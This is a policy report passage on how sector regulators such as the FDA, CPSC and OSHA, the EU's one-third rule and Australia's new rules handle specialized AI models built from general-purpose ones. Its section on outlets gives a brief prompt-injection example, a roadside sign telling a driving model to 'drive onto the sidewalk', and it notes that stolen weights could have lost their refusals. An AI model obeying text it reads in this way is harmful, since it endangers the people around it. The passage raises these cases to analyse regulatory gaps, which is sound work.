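IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through full approval. The true total is probably higher, because FDA finds devices for the list by searching public summaries for AI terms.

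About three-quarters of the AI medical devices FDA has authorized are for radiology, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's summary of its founder's peer-reviewed study. FDA authorized an average of 1.8 AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014, and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. The agency therefore had two decades to learn from about 36 devices before authorizations rose sharply.

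### Changing a model after clearance

FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay much the same after sale. An image-reading model may not, because its maker can retrain it on new scans. If FDA required a new submission after every retraining, companies would put off fixing known weaknesses, but if it never required one, FDA's clearance could end up applying to a version no longer in use.

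In 2019, FDA proposed a solution called a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the company plans to change, and how well the changed device must perform
- **Modification protocol:** which data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what counts as a pass, and how it will release the update
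- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will limit the risks

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make any change the plan describes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It covers all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

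#### A feeding-tube example

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the company will retrain the model to detect a larger share of misplaced tubes and make the software work with more X-ray machines.

FDA leaves the percentages blank, so suppose the original model detects 85% of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the company to show with 95% confidence that the new one detects more than 90%. The company tests the new model on X-rays of 400 misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied none of its training images. The model detects 372:

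372 ÷ 400 = 93%

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The plausible range is 90.5% to 95.5%, so the model passes. If the company had tested the model on only 100 misplaced tubes and it had detected 93, the range would have been about 88% to 98%, so the company could not have released the update. A sensible plan would also limit false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would detect every misplaced tube.

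The company must also show that the software works equally well on the new X-ray machines. It can then change the labeling, tell users and release the update.

Suppose the company uses the same images to teach the software to detect a collapsed lung, and the new function is just as accurate. FDA would still require a new submission, because the plan didn't include that task and so had no agreed way to test it.

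The generality test in frontier AI laws requires someone to decide how many tasks make a model general. FDA's rule avoids this problem because adding even one medical task outside the plan can require the company to return to FDA.

In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to detect instability more reliably and finds that it can now also predict instability. The company can't advertise this unplanned ability without a new submission, but if it doesn't advertise it, FDA might never hear about it.

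#### What FDA doesn't check

Companies run the tests themselves and keep the results in their own records. FDA doesn't intend to review changes again if a company has followed its plan. The agency would see a summary if the company later made a new submission for the device, but a dishonest or careless company could release a bad update before then.

The law does prevent one kind of gradual decline. A rival that wants to show its feeding-tube software is equivalent to this product must compare it with the version FDA originally reviewed, not one that the company updated under its plan. A series of updates that FDA hasn't reviewed therefore can't become the standard for the next device until FDA clears the updated version in a later submission.

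A similar plan could help with driving models. Britain could authorize a car along with a list of permitted changes and the tests for each. The tests would be harder to write than those for feeding tube placement, which is either right or wrong, because careful driving involves thousands of different situations.

### Recalls and clinical testing

FDA's skill in reviewing models hasn't prevented early failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them (6.3%) were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for factors such as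 company type and medical specialty.

A later study suggests clinical testing may matter less than this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But when the researchers modeled a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped heavily.

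Hardware made a bigger difference to recall rates. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some of these recalls may have had little to do with the model. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them, and a test on stored images would probably miss such problems.

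Few companies test whether their AI medical devices improve patients' health. A 2026 review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three devices had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

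Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. A tool that produces a clearer scan in less time may be worth having even if nobody can show that it saves lives. But a model that detects tumors accurately can still do little for patients if their radiologists would have found the same tumors without it.

This evidence is lacking mainly because the law lets companies use the 510(k) route, where they show that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had little clinical evidence behind it, the new one can reach the market with little too, and another company can then use that new device as the comparison for its own. More machine-learning experts at FDA wouldn't change what the law requires companies to prove.

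It is also unclear whether FDA has enough power over devices after they are sold. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office recommended that FDA tell Congress which changes to its powers would help it oversee AI devices. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use. Others want less review. The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA can exempt moderate-risk devices from 510(k), and that exemptions had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device.

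### Devices built on general-purpose language models

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA had given several such devices "breakthrough" status, which offers companies closer contact with the agency during development but doesn't allow them to sell the device.

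One is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. Two others, described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Those two are much harder to test than the feeding-tube software because a draft report can mention any condition visible in the chest, and it can be wrong in its wording as well as its findings.

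Many of these devices use another company's general-purpose model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that device makers often know little about how that model works or what data its developer used, which makes errors hard to trace. A change control plan also works less well for these devices, because the device maker can't describe in advance how another company will change its model.

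In a discussion paper published in August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate these devices. One idea is to base the level of scrutiny on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Another is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. The company would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it works under realistic conditions.

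FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This may be unavoidable, since nobody can test every question a patient might ask. But FDA would then depend most on monitoring after sale, where people already doubt that its powers are adequate.

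National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring might have to cover the underlying general-purpose model as well as the device. The FDA mostly deals with the device maker, so, like Ofcom, it could struggle to get information from the model's developer. A frontier AI law that required developers to notify device makers of major changes to their models would help.

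The paper isn't a policy, and the FDA still has to work through hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The FDA's head of digital health has said the agency aims to produce formal guidance.

FDA built its skill on much smaller models. Suppose an image reader uses 10^10 operations to examine one X-ray, and its maker trains it on a million X-rays, 100 times each. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as examining it:

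3 × 10^10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than one three-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. FDA's record is good evidence that a sector regulator can learn to judge models of this kind, but very weak evidence that the same reviewers could judge a frontier model. FDA's own discussion paper suggests that the reviewers would need different methods for that.

### The 2025 staff cuts

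FDA's expertise proved easy to disrupt. In February 2025, the government dismissed many recently hired device staff, including AI specialists, then within days asked many of them to return. In late March, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs across FDA, though it said device reviewers would keep their jobs. Layoff notices followed on April 1.

These cuts didn't visibly slow the authorization of AI devices. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 253 authorizations in 2024, and GigHz reports 331 in 2025. The FDA may have added some 2024 devices to its list after the blog's count, so the real increase could be smaller. The totals also can't show whether reviewers had less time to question companies' evidence, or whether experienced staff left because they no longer trusted the agency to keep them.

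### A general-purpose robot at home and at work

In late 2025, Figure AI put its Figure 03 robot into homes for early testing. 1X Technologies began selling its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* says NEO does about 60–70% of its work by itself. For the rest, a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and can see into the customer's home.

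A frontier AI law would probably not cover the models in these robots today. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Figure's Helix model was trained with less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP. The law might cover a general-purpose model used to run a robot.

Existing safety laws in the United States apply to humanoid home robots. Mondaq concludes that the country has no coherent framework for these robots, which is fair if it refers to rules written specifically for them. The table compares the two agencies responsible for the existing laws with the FDA.

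| | FDA | CPSC | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Device makers | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products | Employers |
| Check before sale or use | Review of most AI devices | No approval of robots | No approval of robots |
| Main powers after harm | Incident reports and recalls | Defect reports and recalls | Inspections, fines and orders to fix hazards |
| Fees from companies for reviewing products | Yes | No | No |

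#### The home

CPSC is responsible for thousands of types of products. CPSC (2026) posted six warnings in one day in April, on products including pool drain covers, bed rails and heated insoles. The agency had roughly 500 employees in 2025, so it can't keep a specialist for every kind of product.

Companies must tell CPSC within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can penalize them if they don't. According to CPSC, the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed in 2026 to pay almost $17 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately. A robot maker that concealed a series of falls could face a similar case.

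CPSC can also write mandatory standards, but the law requires it to rely on voluntary industry standards when they would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow them. Its rules work best for hazards that are easy to measure. CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys* concerns figures that violated the toy standard because a child could swallow their magnets. A laboratory can measure a magnet's strength and size in minutes, but there is no equally simple test for whether a robot will recognize a baby on the stairs.

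CPSC staff published a paper on AI in consumer products in 2021, but the agency has no mandatory standard for learned robot behavior. President Trump dismissed three of its five commissioners in 2025, and by that September only one remained. The administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department. CPSC still issues recalls, but it is poorly placed to build a new technical team.

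#### The workplace

OSHA regulates employers, so if a warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand, the agency would normally take action against the warehouse's owner instead of the robot's maker. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs, and on every employer's duty to remove recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers.

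The word "recognized" is a problem when the technology is new. OSHA can usually show that an industry knows about the danger of an unguarded blade, but it would have more trouble if a learned model did something that neither the employer nor the robot's maker had seen before.

OSHA and its state partners have had about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million workers, or one for every 70,000. In 2025, the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, less than the price of one NEO. Repeated or willful violations can bring larger fines, but the basic fine won't deter a company that owns hundreds of robots.

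#### The standards they would rely on

Both agencies would probably use standards written by industry bodies. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, and UL 3300 covers several kinds of consumer and service robots. They mainly deal with hazards such as excessive force, speed, sharp edges and electrical faults.

A limit on force is useful even for a robot that learns, because the limit can work whatever commands the model outputs. If the motors can't squeeze hard enough to break a finger, nobody has to predict every situation in which the model might output a command that would. But a robot can do serious harm without using much force, for example by leaving a gas burner on or handing a child the wrong medicine.

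Humanoids also make the usual emergency stop less reliable. Cutting the power normally makes a factory arm safe, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone. Industry experts have been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance, but it would not settle how to test a robot's decisions.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning.

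In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission blocked new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots before sale over security concerns that attackers could take over the robots or misuse their data, according to New Atlas' *If you planned to buy a Chinese robot in the US*. The ban doesn't establish whether American-made robots are safe around young children.

#### Who was in control

Suppose a NEO drops a pan of hot oil on its owner's foot. CPSC would need to find out whether the model or the remote operator was moving the arm, as investigators did when a Waymo remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. If it was the model, the agency would also need to know which version it was and whether 1X had tested it with hot pans. If the oil instead burned a cleaner whose employer had sent her to the house, OSHA might have to investigate too.

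CPSC could hire an outside laboratory to examine the robot, but the important evidence would be in the company's logs. Requiring companies to record each change of control would cost little and save investigators a lot of trouble.

### Whether other agencies can copy FDA

FDA's biggest advantage is that companies must give it evidence before they can sell most AI devices. NHTSA and CPSC mostly learn about a product after something has gone wrong, and must then ask for the records. FDA's reviewers see successful devices as well as failures, which helps them recognize good evidence.

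Fees turn this work into jobs. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the standard fee was about $26,000 for a 510(k) submission and $579,000 for full approval. If every AI device that FDA authorized in 2025 had paid the lower fee, the total would have been:

331 × $26,000 ≈ $8.6 million

That fee income would pay for 43 specialists at $200,000 each. The real number would be lower, because small companies pay less and the fees also have to support other parts of the review. But the income grows as companies submit more devices, unlike the EHRC's frozen budget or CPSC's.

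Congress could give CPSC the same two tools, although fees would work less well for a small industry. If ten companies each submitted one robot a year, the 510(k) fee would bring in $260,000, enough to pay one specialist. The full-approval fee would bring in $5.8 million, enough to pay 29. Large robot makers could afford the full-approval fee, but a start-up might not, so Congress would probably have to pay for the first few years.

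Copying the 510(k) route as well would be a mistake, because the first home robots to reach the market would become the standard for later ones, even if nobody had tested them properly. A better system would require real evidence for every new kind of robot and use something like a change control plan for updates. For example, a company could add new kitchen tasks under an agreed test but would need a new review before its robot could lift people out of bed.

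FDA's experience would take the longest to copy. It took FDA more than five years to go from its 2019 proposal on changing models to final guidance in December 2024, even though it already had staff, fees and a long record of earlier devices. CPSC has no comparable record for robots that run on learned models, and it can't create one by hiring a few engineers.

CPSC could start collecting incident reports on home robots now. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a good model, and Congress could give CPSC clear authority to issue a similar one. Robot makers would report serious falls, burns and collisions, along with the software version and whether a person was controlling the robot. Only a few companies sell these robots, so the reports would be cheap to collect, and CPSC would have several years of evidence by the time home robots became common.

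## Models that carry abilities from one sector to another

Road, medical and product-safety agencies judge a product by how well it does its own job. NHTSA wouldn't normally check whether a driving model knew chemistry, and CPSC wouldn't check whether a home robot could write a computer virus. Supporters of a frontier AI law can argue that a model may have such abilities anyway, and may carry them from one sector to another without any regulator noticing. This is their strongest argument for covering specialized models. It combines three claims:

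- Inheritance: a specialized model made from a general-purpose one may keep abilities that its regulator never looks for.
- Transfer: a company may reuse one model in products that answer to different regulators.
- Common fault: one error in a general-purpose model may appear in several sectors at once.

All three depend on what a company reuses. If it reuses a model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), the new model starts with what the old one had learned. Reusing only the architecture, or basic design, passes on no abilities, because the new model's weights start as random numbers. A second model trained on the same data can learn similar things, but it has to learn them again. Shared tools, such as chips and simulators, affect how a company trains and tests a model but don't give it another model's abilities. Training one model on another's outputs, as Meta does with GEM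 and its smaller ad models, can pass on some of the first model's abilities without copying its weights.

### Three models made from Gemini

Waymo built EMMA, a driving model for research, by further training Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, one of the smallest models in Google's first Gemini generation, on driving records (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *EMMA*). EMMA takes in camera images, the car's recent positions and a route instruction such as "turn left", then writes the car's next positions as ordinary text. The researchers chose text so that EMMA could reuse as much of Gemini's knowledge as possible.

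To measure what Gemini contributed, the researchers also trained a version that started from random numbers. They tested both on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes. The randomly started version's predicted paths were off by an average of 0.37 meters, compared with 0.32 meters for the Gemini version, about 14% less. Adding punctuation and some redundant words to the model's lists of road coordinates also improved its lane maps by up to 10%, which the researchers credit to Gemini's training on language.

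EMMA therefore inherited something useful. The tests covered only driving tasks, such as planning a path and detecting other vehicles, so they don't show whether EMMA could still answer a chemistry question. Hwang and colleagues also described obstacles to using EMMA on real roads, including its inability to combine camera images with data from radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

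YouTube already recommends videos with a model made from Gemini. He, Heldt and colleagues describe the method in *PLUM* (2025). They gave each video a short code and started with the weights of a small Gemini 1.5 model. They first trained the model further on viewing histories and on text about videos, such as titles and descriptions. This extra training took about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. They then trained the model to predict the codes of videos a person might watch next.

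The team compared four versions. Each score below is the share of tests in which a version's top ten suggestions included the video the person chose.

| Starting point | Without the extra training | With the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini weights | 0.23 | 0.28 |

With the extra training, starting from Gemini's weights rather than random ones barely improved the recommendations, but it greatly improved the model's language. The Gemini version could still write free text and, after seeing a few examples, sensibly complete a sentence about a video. The randomly started version struggled to form a coherent phrase.

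These language examples come from before the final training stage, which trains the model to output video codes. The model that chooses videos may have lost much of its language ability. But He and colleagues suggest that future versions could produce both video codes and natural language, so YouTube may have a reason to preserve it.

Google's robot models provide the clearest evidence that specialized models inherit abilities from general ones. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a family of models built on Gemini 2.0. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later generation in which one model plans the task and another turns each step into movements. If the task is to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can look up the weather and instruct the action model to pack a rain jacket.

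Google DeepMind says the planner "fully retains Gemini's capabilities". It tested the planner on image questions, difficult science questions and programming problems, and found its general ability comparable to that of other models in its class. The same claim doesn't apply to the action model, which is smaller and specializes in movement. A safety agency that tested only the robot's arm movements would learn very little about what the planner could do.

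### What survives specialization

Robot researchers have measured how much general ability a model loses in specialized training. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), they trained Qwen3-VL, a small model that can discuss images, only on records of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing the robot data with an equal amount of general questions about images didn't prevent the loss.

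POPE uses yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed at random would get about half of them right. The robot model's score near zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have had some of the knowledge needed to answer. A regulator could ask such a model a few questions, get gibberish and wrongly conclude that its general abilities were gone.

Some lost abilities are easy to restore. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes a method that merges a robot model's parameters with those of the model it came from, without retraining either. A robot maker could use it to put general abilities back into a product after a regulator had tested the narrower version. The method wouldn't help a criminal much, because anyone who can use it already has the original model.

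Other methods avoid most of the loss. *Bring Back Language to Actions* describes developers who leave the original model unchanged and train only a small added part to control the robot. In *Actions as Language* (2025), researchers described movements in ordinary words, so robot training looked more like what the model had already learned and they needed to train only a small set of added parameters. In more than 800 experiments on real robots and tests with questions about images, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages.

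*LangForce* (2026) also reports that a robot model kept its general abilities when people gave it instructions in language. Its main experiments used the same 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that did badly in *TwinBrainVLA*. The training method can therefore matter more than the original model or the fact that the new model controls a robot.

Developers also have a commercial reason to preserve general abilities. *MAPS* (2025) reviews studies that link forgetting to robots' failures with new tasks, places and instructions. In *LangForce*, the full method completed an average of 66.5% of simulated tasks, compared with 55.2% for the standard approach. A home robot needs to work in unfamiliar kitchens, so its maker will probably want to keep much of the original model's knowledge.

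This evidence supports the inheritance claim, but it doesn't show that cars or robots now contain dangerous abilities. The tests mostly involve images, science, programming and language, and several of the models are far smaller than those frontier laws are meant to cover. A carmaker that adapts a small model can't inherit hacking skills that only a much larger one has. That protection will weaken if carmakers start with larger models or if small models become much more capable.

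### One model in several products

Tesla is an obvious test of the transfer claim because it makes cars and is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot. Tesla says in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025), that it is applying its AI "learnings" from self-driving to robots such as Optimus. That could mean shared weights, but it could also mean training methods, data or engineers' experience.

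In June 2026, Tesla advertised a conference talk on its "foundation models for robotics", which turn camera images directly into movements. It advertised a separate talk on its driving model. It is unclear from either description whether the car and the robot use the same weights, so for now Tesla is an example of shared know-how and only a possible example of transferred abilities.

A regulator would care whether Tesla's Optimus robot used the same weights as its driving software or only the same training methods. NHTSA is investigating whether the driving software fails to recognize when glare or dust has blinded its cameras. If Optimus used the same weights, CPSC would want to know about that investigation, because the robot might carry a hot pan without recognizing that glare from a window had blinded its cameras. If Tesla had reused only the training methods, CPSC could learn much less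 about the robot from the driving crashes.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives better evidence of transfer, although only between robots. Google DeepMind used one model to control two different pairs of robot arms and a humanoid, without retraining it for each. It then tested robots on tasks for which it had training data only from another type of robot. Some of these skills carried over, including from one pair of arms to the humanoid.

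Google DeepMind's method for transferring skills helped less with the humanoid, possibly because its body is so different from the others. Transferring skills from a car to a humanoid should be harder still. The car's ability to recognize people, obstacles and bad light seems more likely to carry over than its ability to steer.

Moving a robot model into a new field may not take much work. *Gemini Robotics* reports that the earlier generation could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. A company could therefore adapt a warehouse robot for home use without a training run large enough to interest a frontier regulator. In the United States, responsibility would move from OSHA to CPSC, and CPSC might not know how the warehouse robots had failed.

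Even without a frontier AI law, Congress could require a robot maker to tell CPSC which model its product uses, which other products use the same weights, and whether another regulator has opened an investigation. The maker would need little time to answer, and CPSC could then ask NHTSA or OSHA what they know.

### One error in several sectors

The common-fault claim has the least evidence. There appears to be no documented case of one error in a general-purpose model causing failures in several separately regulated sectors, but companies already share models in ways that could cause such failures.

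Google DeepMind says that building its robot models on Gemini's weights helps them follow the company's policies against hate speech, sexual content and the release of personal information. If Gemini's protections had a gap, the robots could inherit it, and so could any medical or customer-service product built on the same model.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* shows how a general-purpose model's mistakes can make a robot fail. When Google DeepMind used one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, the robot failed 44.5% of subtasks, with 25.5 percentage points due to bad plans or instructions. With the specialized planner, total failures fell to 22% and planning failures to 9%. If many robot makers used the same off-the-shelf planner, they might all see similar failures and each look for the cause in its own robot.

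A shared fault can also reach a product through a company's tools. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, into a driving simulator. Waymo describes the adaptation as additional training, which means the simulator reuses Genie 3's weights. Waymo can use the simulator to rehearse events its cars have never recorded, such as meeting an elephant.

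This simulator doesn't drive Waymo's taxis, so they don't acquire Genie 3's abilities through it. But if it made floodwater look shallower than it is, Waymo's driving model might pass a simulated flood test and then misjudge a real flood. A delivery-robot company that tested its machines in scenes from Genie 3 could have the same problem, and a regulator that examined only the two companies' control models would miss the connection.

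Sector regulators are badly placed to notice faults that are rare in each field. Suppose four regulators each normally see two unexplained failures a year, and a shared fault raises this to five in each sector. If failures occur independently, a single regulator would see five or more by chance about once in 19 years, so it might reasonably attribute them to bad luck. Across all four sectors, the total would rise from eight to 20, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 years.

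This is a good reason to pool incident reports and have them name the underlying model and version. It isn't a strong reason to make every specialized model follow a frontier law, because the four regulators could share a database and ask the general-purpose model's developer to fix the fault. A frontier law would help most in dealing with that developer, since it could require the developer to investigate and warn everyone else who uses the model.

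Google's models also come from different generations of Gemini: EMMA from 1.0, YouTube's recommender from 1.5 and the first Gemini Robotics models from 2.0. An error in one generation's weights wouldn't necessarily appear in the others, although an error in data used for all three might.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a carmaker that adapts another company's general-purpose model becomes the adapted model's legal provider only if it changes the model significantly. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the change can be to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of a significant change is that the modification took more than one third of the original model's training compute.

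Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a carmaker uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to turn it into a driving model. The carmaker's training would take about two weeks on the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples.

One third of the original: (3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

The adaptation as a share of the original: (5 × 10^24) ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 17%

The carmaker has itself used only half the compute that would normally make it the provider of a general-purpose model. It therefore has no provider duties, even though the total compute behind its driving model is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

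If the carmaker doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the carmaker should instead use one third of 10^25 when the original carries systemic risk, according to Freshfields.

| What the carmaker knows about the original | One-third line (FLOP) | Adaptation (FLOP) | Is the carmaker presumed to be the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | No |
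| It carries systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |

The same model therefore has different legal consequences depending on what the original developer discloses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) omits this condition and gives one third of 10^25 as the threshold for every original model with systemic risk. On that reading, the carmaker would be the provider in both cases. But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* and Freshfields both describe the fixed figure as a fallback. The European Commission's explanation also compares the modification's compute with the original model's.

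Above the line, the carmaker would normally have to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the carmaker takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The original developer may still have duties. All of this assumes that the adapted model is still general-purpose. If it could now only drive, the carmaker would have a good argument that the rules for general-purpose models didn't apply.

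Under the one-third rule, small companies don't have to test a frontier model every time they adapt one. But because the limit is a third of the compute used to train the original model, the rule also allows very large modifications. A company could use almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) without reaching the limit.

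Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. The merging method in *Bring Back Language to Actions* restores general abilities with no extra training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission counts the compute used for merging toward a model's total, but the merge uses very little. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a change significant below that threshold, but it would first have to learn about the change.

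Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that when the original provider specializes its model, or has someone do it on its behalf, the result remains part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute this takes. Google therefore can't use the one-third rule to separate Gemini Robotics from Gemini. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Waymo, which has the same parent company but develops its own driving models.

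### The case for leaving the adapted model to its sector

Supporters of sector regulation have a good reply to the inheritance claim, which is that a car's model can't use an ability if the car gives it no way to do so. Even if a model adapted for driving retained information on how to make a toxin, it might only be able to steer, brake or accelerate. NHTSA would then be right to focus on how the car responds to red lights and school buses.

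The adapted model is also unlikely to be better at hacking or weapon-making than the original, because driving records don't teach either skill. If a frontier law has already made the developer test the original for these abilities, testing the car's model would mostly duplicate that work. The EU requires the developer to explain its model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models.

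However, this second point assumes that some law covers the original model. It supports keeping driving models out of a frontier law, but it doesn't support going without one. The sector approach to adapted models is much safer when someone regulates the originals. Britain has no frontier law, so a driving model there could come from an original that nobody had to test.

How far the argument about outlets works depends on the product:

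| Model | What the developer reused | Outlet for general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Gemini weights | Text about driving, which a car could limit to the planned path |
| YouTube's recommender | Gemini weights | Very little, since it outputs video codes |
| Gemini Robotics planner | Gemini weights | Conversation, web search and computer code |
| Waymo's simulator | Genie 3 weights | Simulated scenes inside the company |
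| Optimus | "Learnings" from self-driving; weights unknown | Movement; any others unknown |

The argument is strong for YouTube's recommender and for a car that passes only a planned path to its steering and brakes. It doesn't work for a robot with Google's planner, because Google designed the planner to talk, search the web and write code. An inherited ability can also cause harm through a system's normal outputs. For example, if a driving model can read and follow instructions, someone could hold up a sign that says "drive onto the sidewalk" and the model might steer there. NHTSA could easily test for this, but it would have to know that the model came from one that follows written instructions.

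#### Stolen and published weights

A product limits what a model can do only while the model stays inside it. Suppose a carmaker stores an adapted model in 100,000 cars and a thief copies the weights from one of them. The thief can connect the model to a keyboard, try to restore the abilities it lost in adaptation, and ask it anything.

A carmaker below the one-third threshold isn't a provider, so it has no EU duty to protect a systemic-risk model from theft, even though its cars may be the easiest place to steal a copy. A road-safety agency would worry about hackers taking control of a car, but it has less reason to worry about someone copying the model without affecting how the car works.

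The danger of a stolen model depends on what it can still do. Theft of a small driving model that can no longer answer questions would mainly harm the carmaker. Theft of a large one that had kept the abilities of the model it was adapted from would be much worse, especially if driving training had made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A sensible rule would base protection of the weights on the abilities that remain, regardless of how much compute the adaptation took.

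If the original developer has already published the model's weights, protecting the carmaker's copy would do little good, because nobody needs to steal the weights from a car. Regulation of the original model would have had to work before publication. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make every robot maker install it.

Companies that build on a published model may also know less about it. The EU exempts open-source developers from giving these companies documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk. A robot maker, for example, can examine the weights but may not know how the developer tested the model.

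The EU does close one gap in upstream coverage by making someone in Europe responsible for a model whose developer stayed out of the market. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and a carmaker puts the model into a product there anyway, the carmaker becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't modified the model.

#### Models trained from scratch

Regulating upstream general-purpose models can't help if a specialized model wasn't built from one. Meta's GEM began as an ad model, and a carmaker could likewise train a driving model from scratch. A frontier law that covers only general-purpose models would exclude both at first. Either company might then teach its model to talk or handle household objects, and the company itself would decide whether the model had become general-purpose.

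Suppose Tesla trained one model from scratch to drive cars, assemble parts in a factory and wash dishes. NHTSA, OSHA and CPSC would each treat it as a different product. The EU might not treat it as a general-purpose model, because it would output only movements, and the Commission's rough test requires a model to generate language, images or video. The model could then be used in three regulated fields without anyone being responsible for checking what else it had learned.

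The company would at least know when it put the model into a second kind of product. A law could require it to notify both regulators then, describe what the model can now do, and arrange a test of its broader abilities if it had gained language, coding or web access. AISI could run that test in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run it in the United States. This requirement would catch a change that the original compute figure can't show, and a company that only made cars would have nothing extra to file.

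## Australia's frontier rules alongside existing regulators

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 left AI to the laws and regulators that already covered each field. Eleven months later, the government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them. Existing regulators will keep their powers over cars, medical devices and banks, so a specialized model built from a general-purpose one could soon fall under two regulators.

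### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

The Australian Government began with a much broader idea. In its January 2024 *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, it promised to consider mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings and recognized that frontier or general-purpose models might need specific duties.

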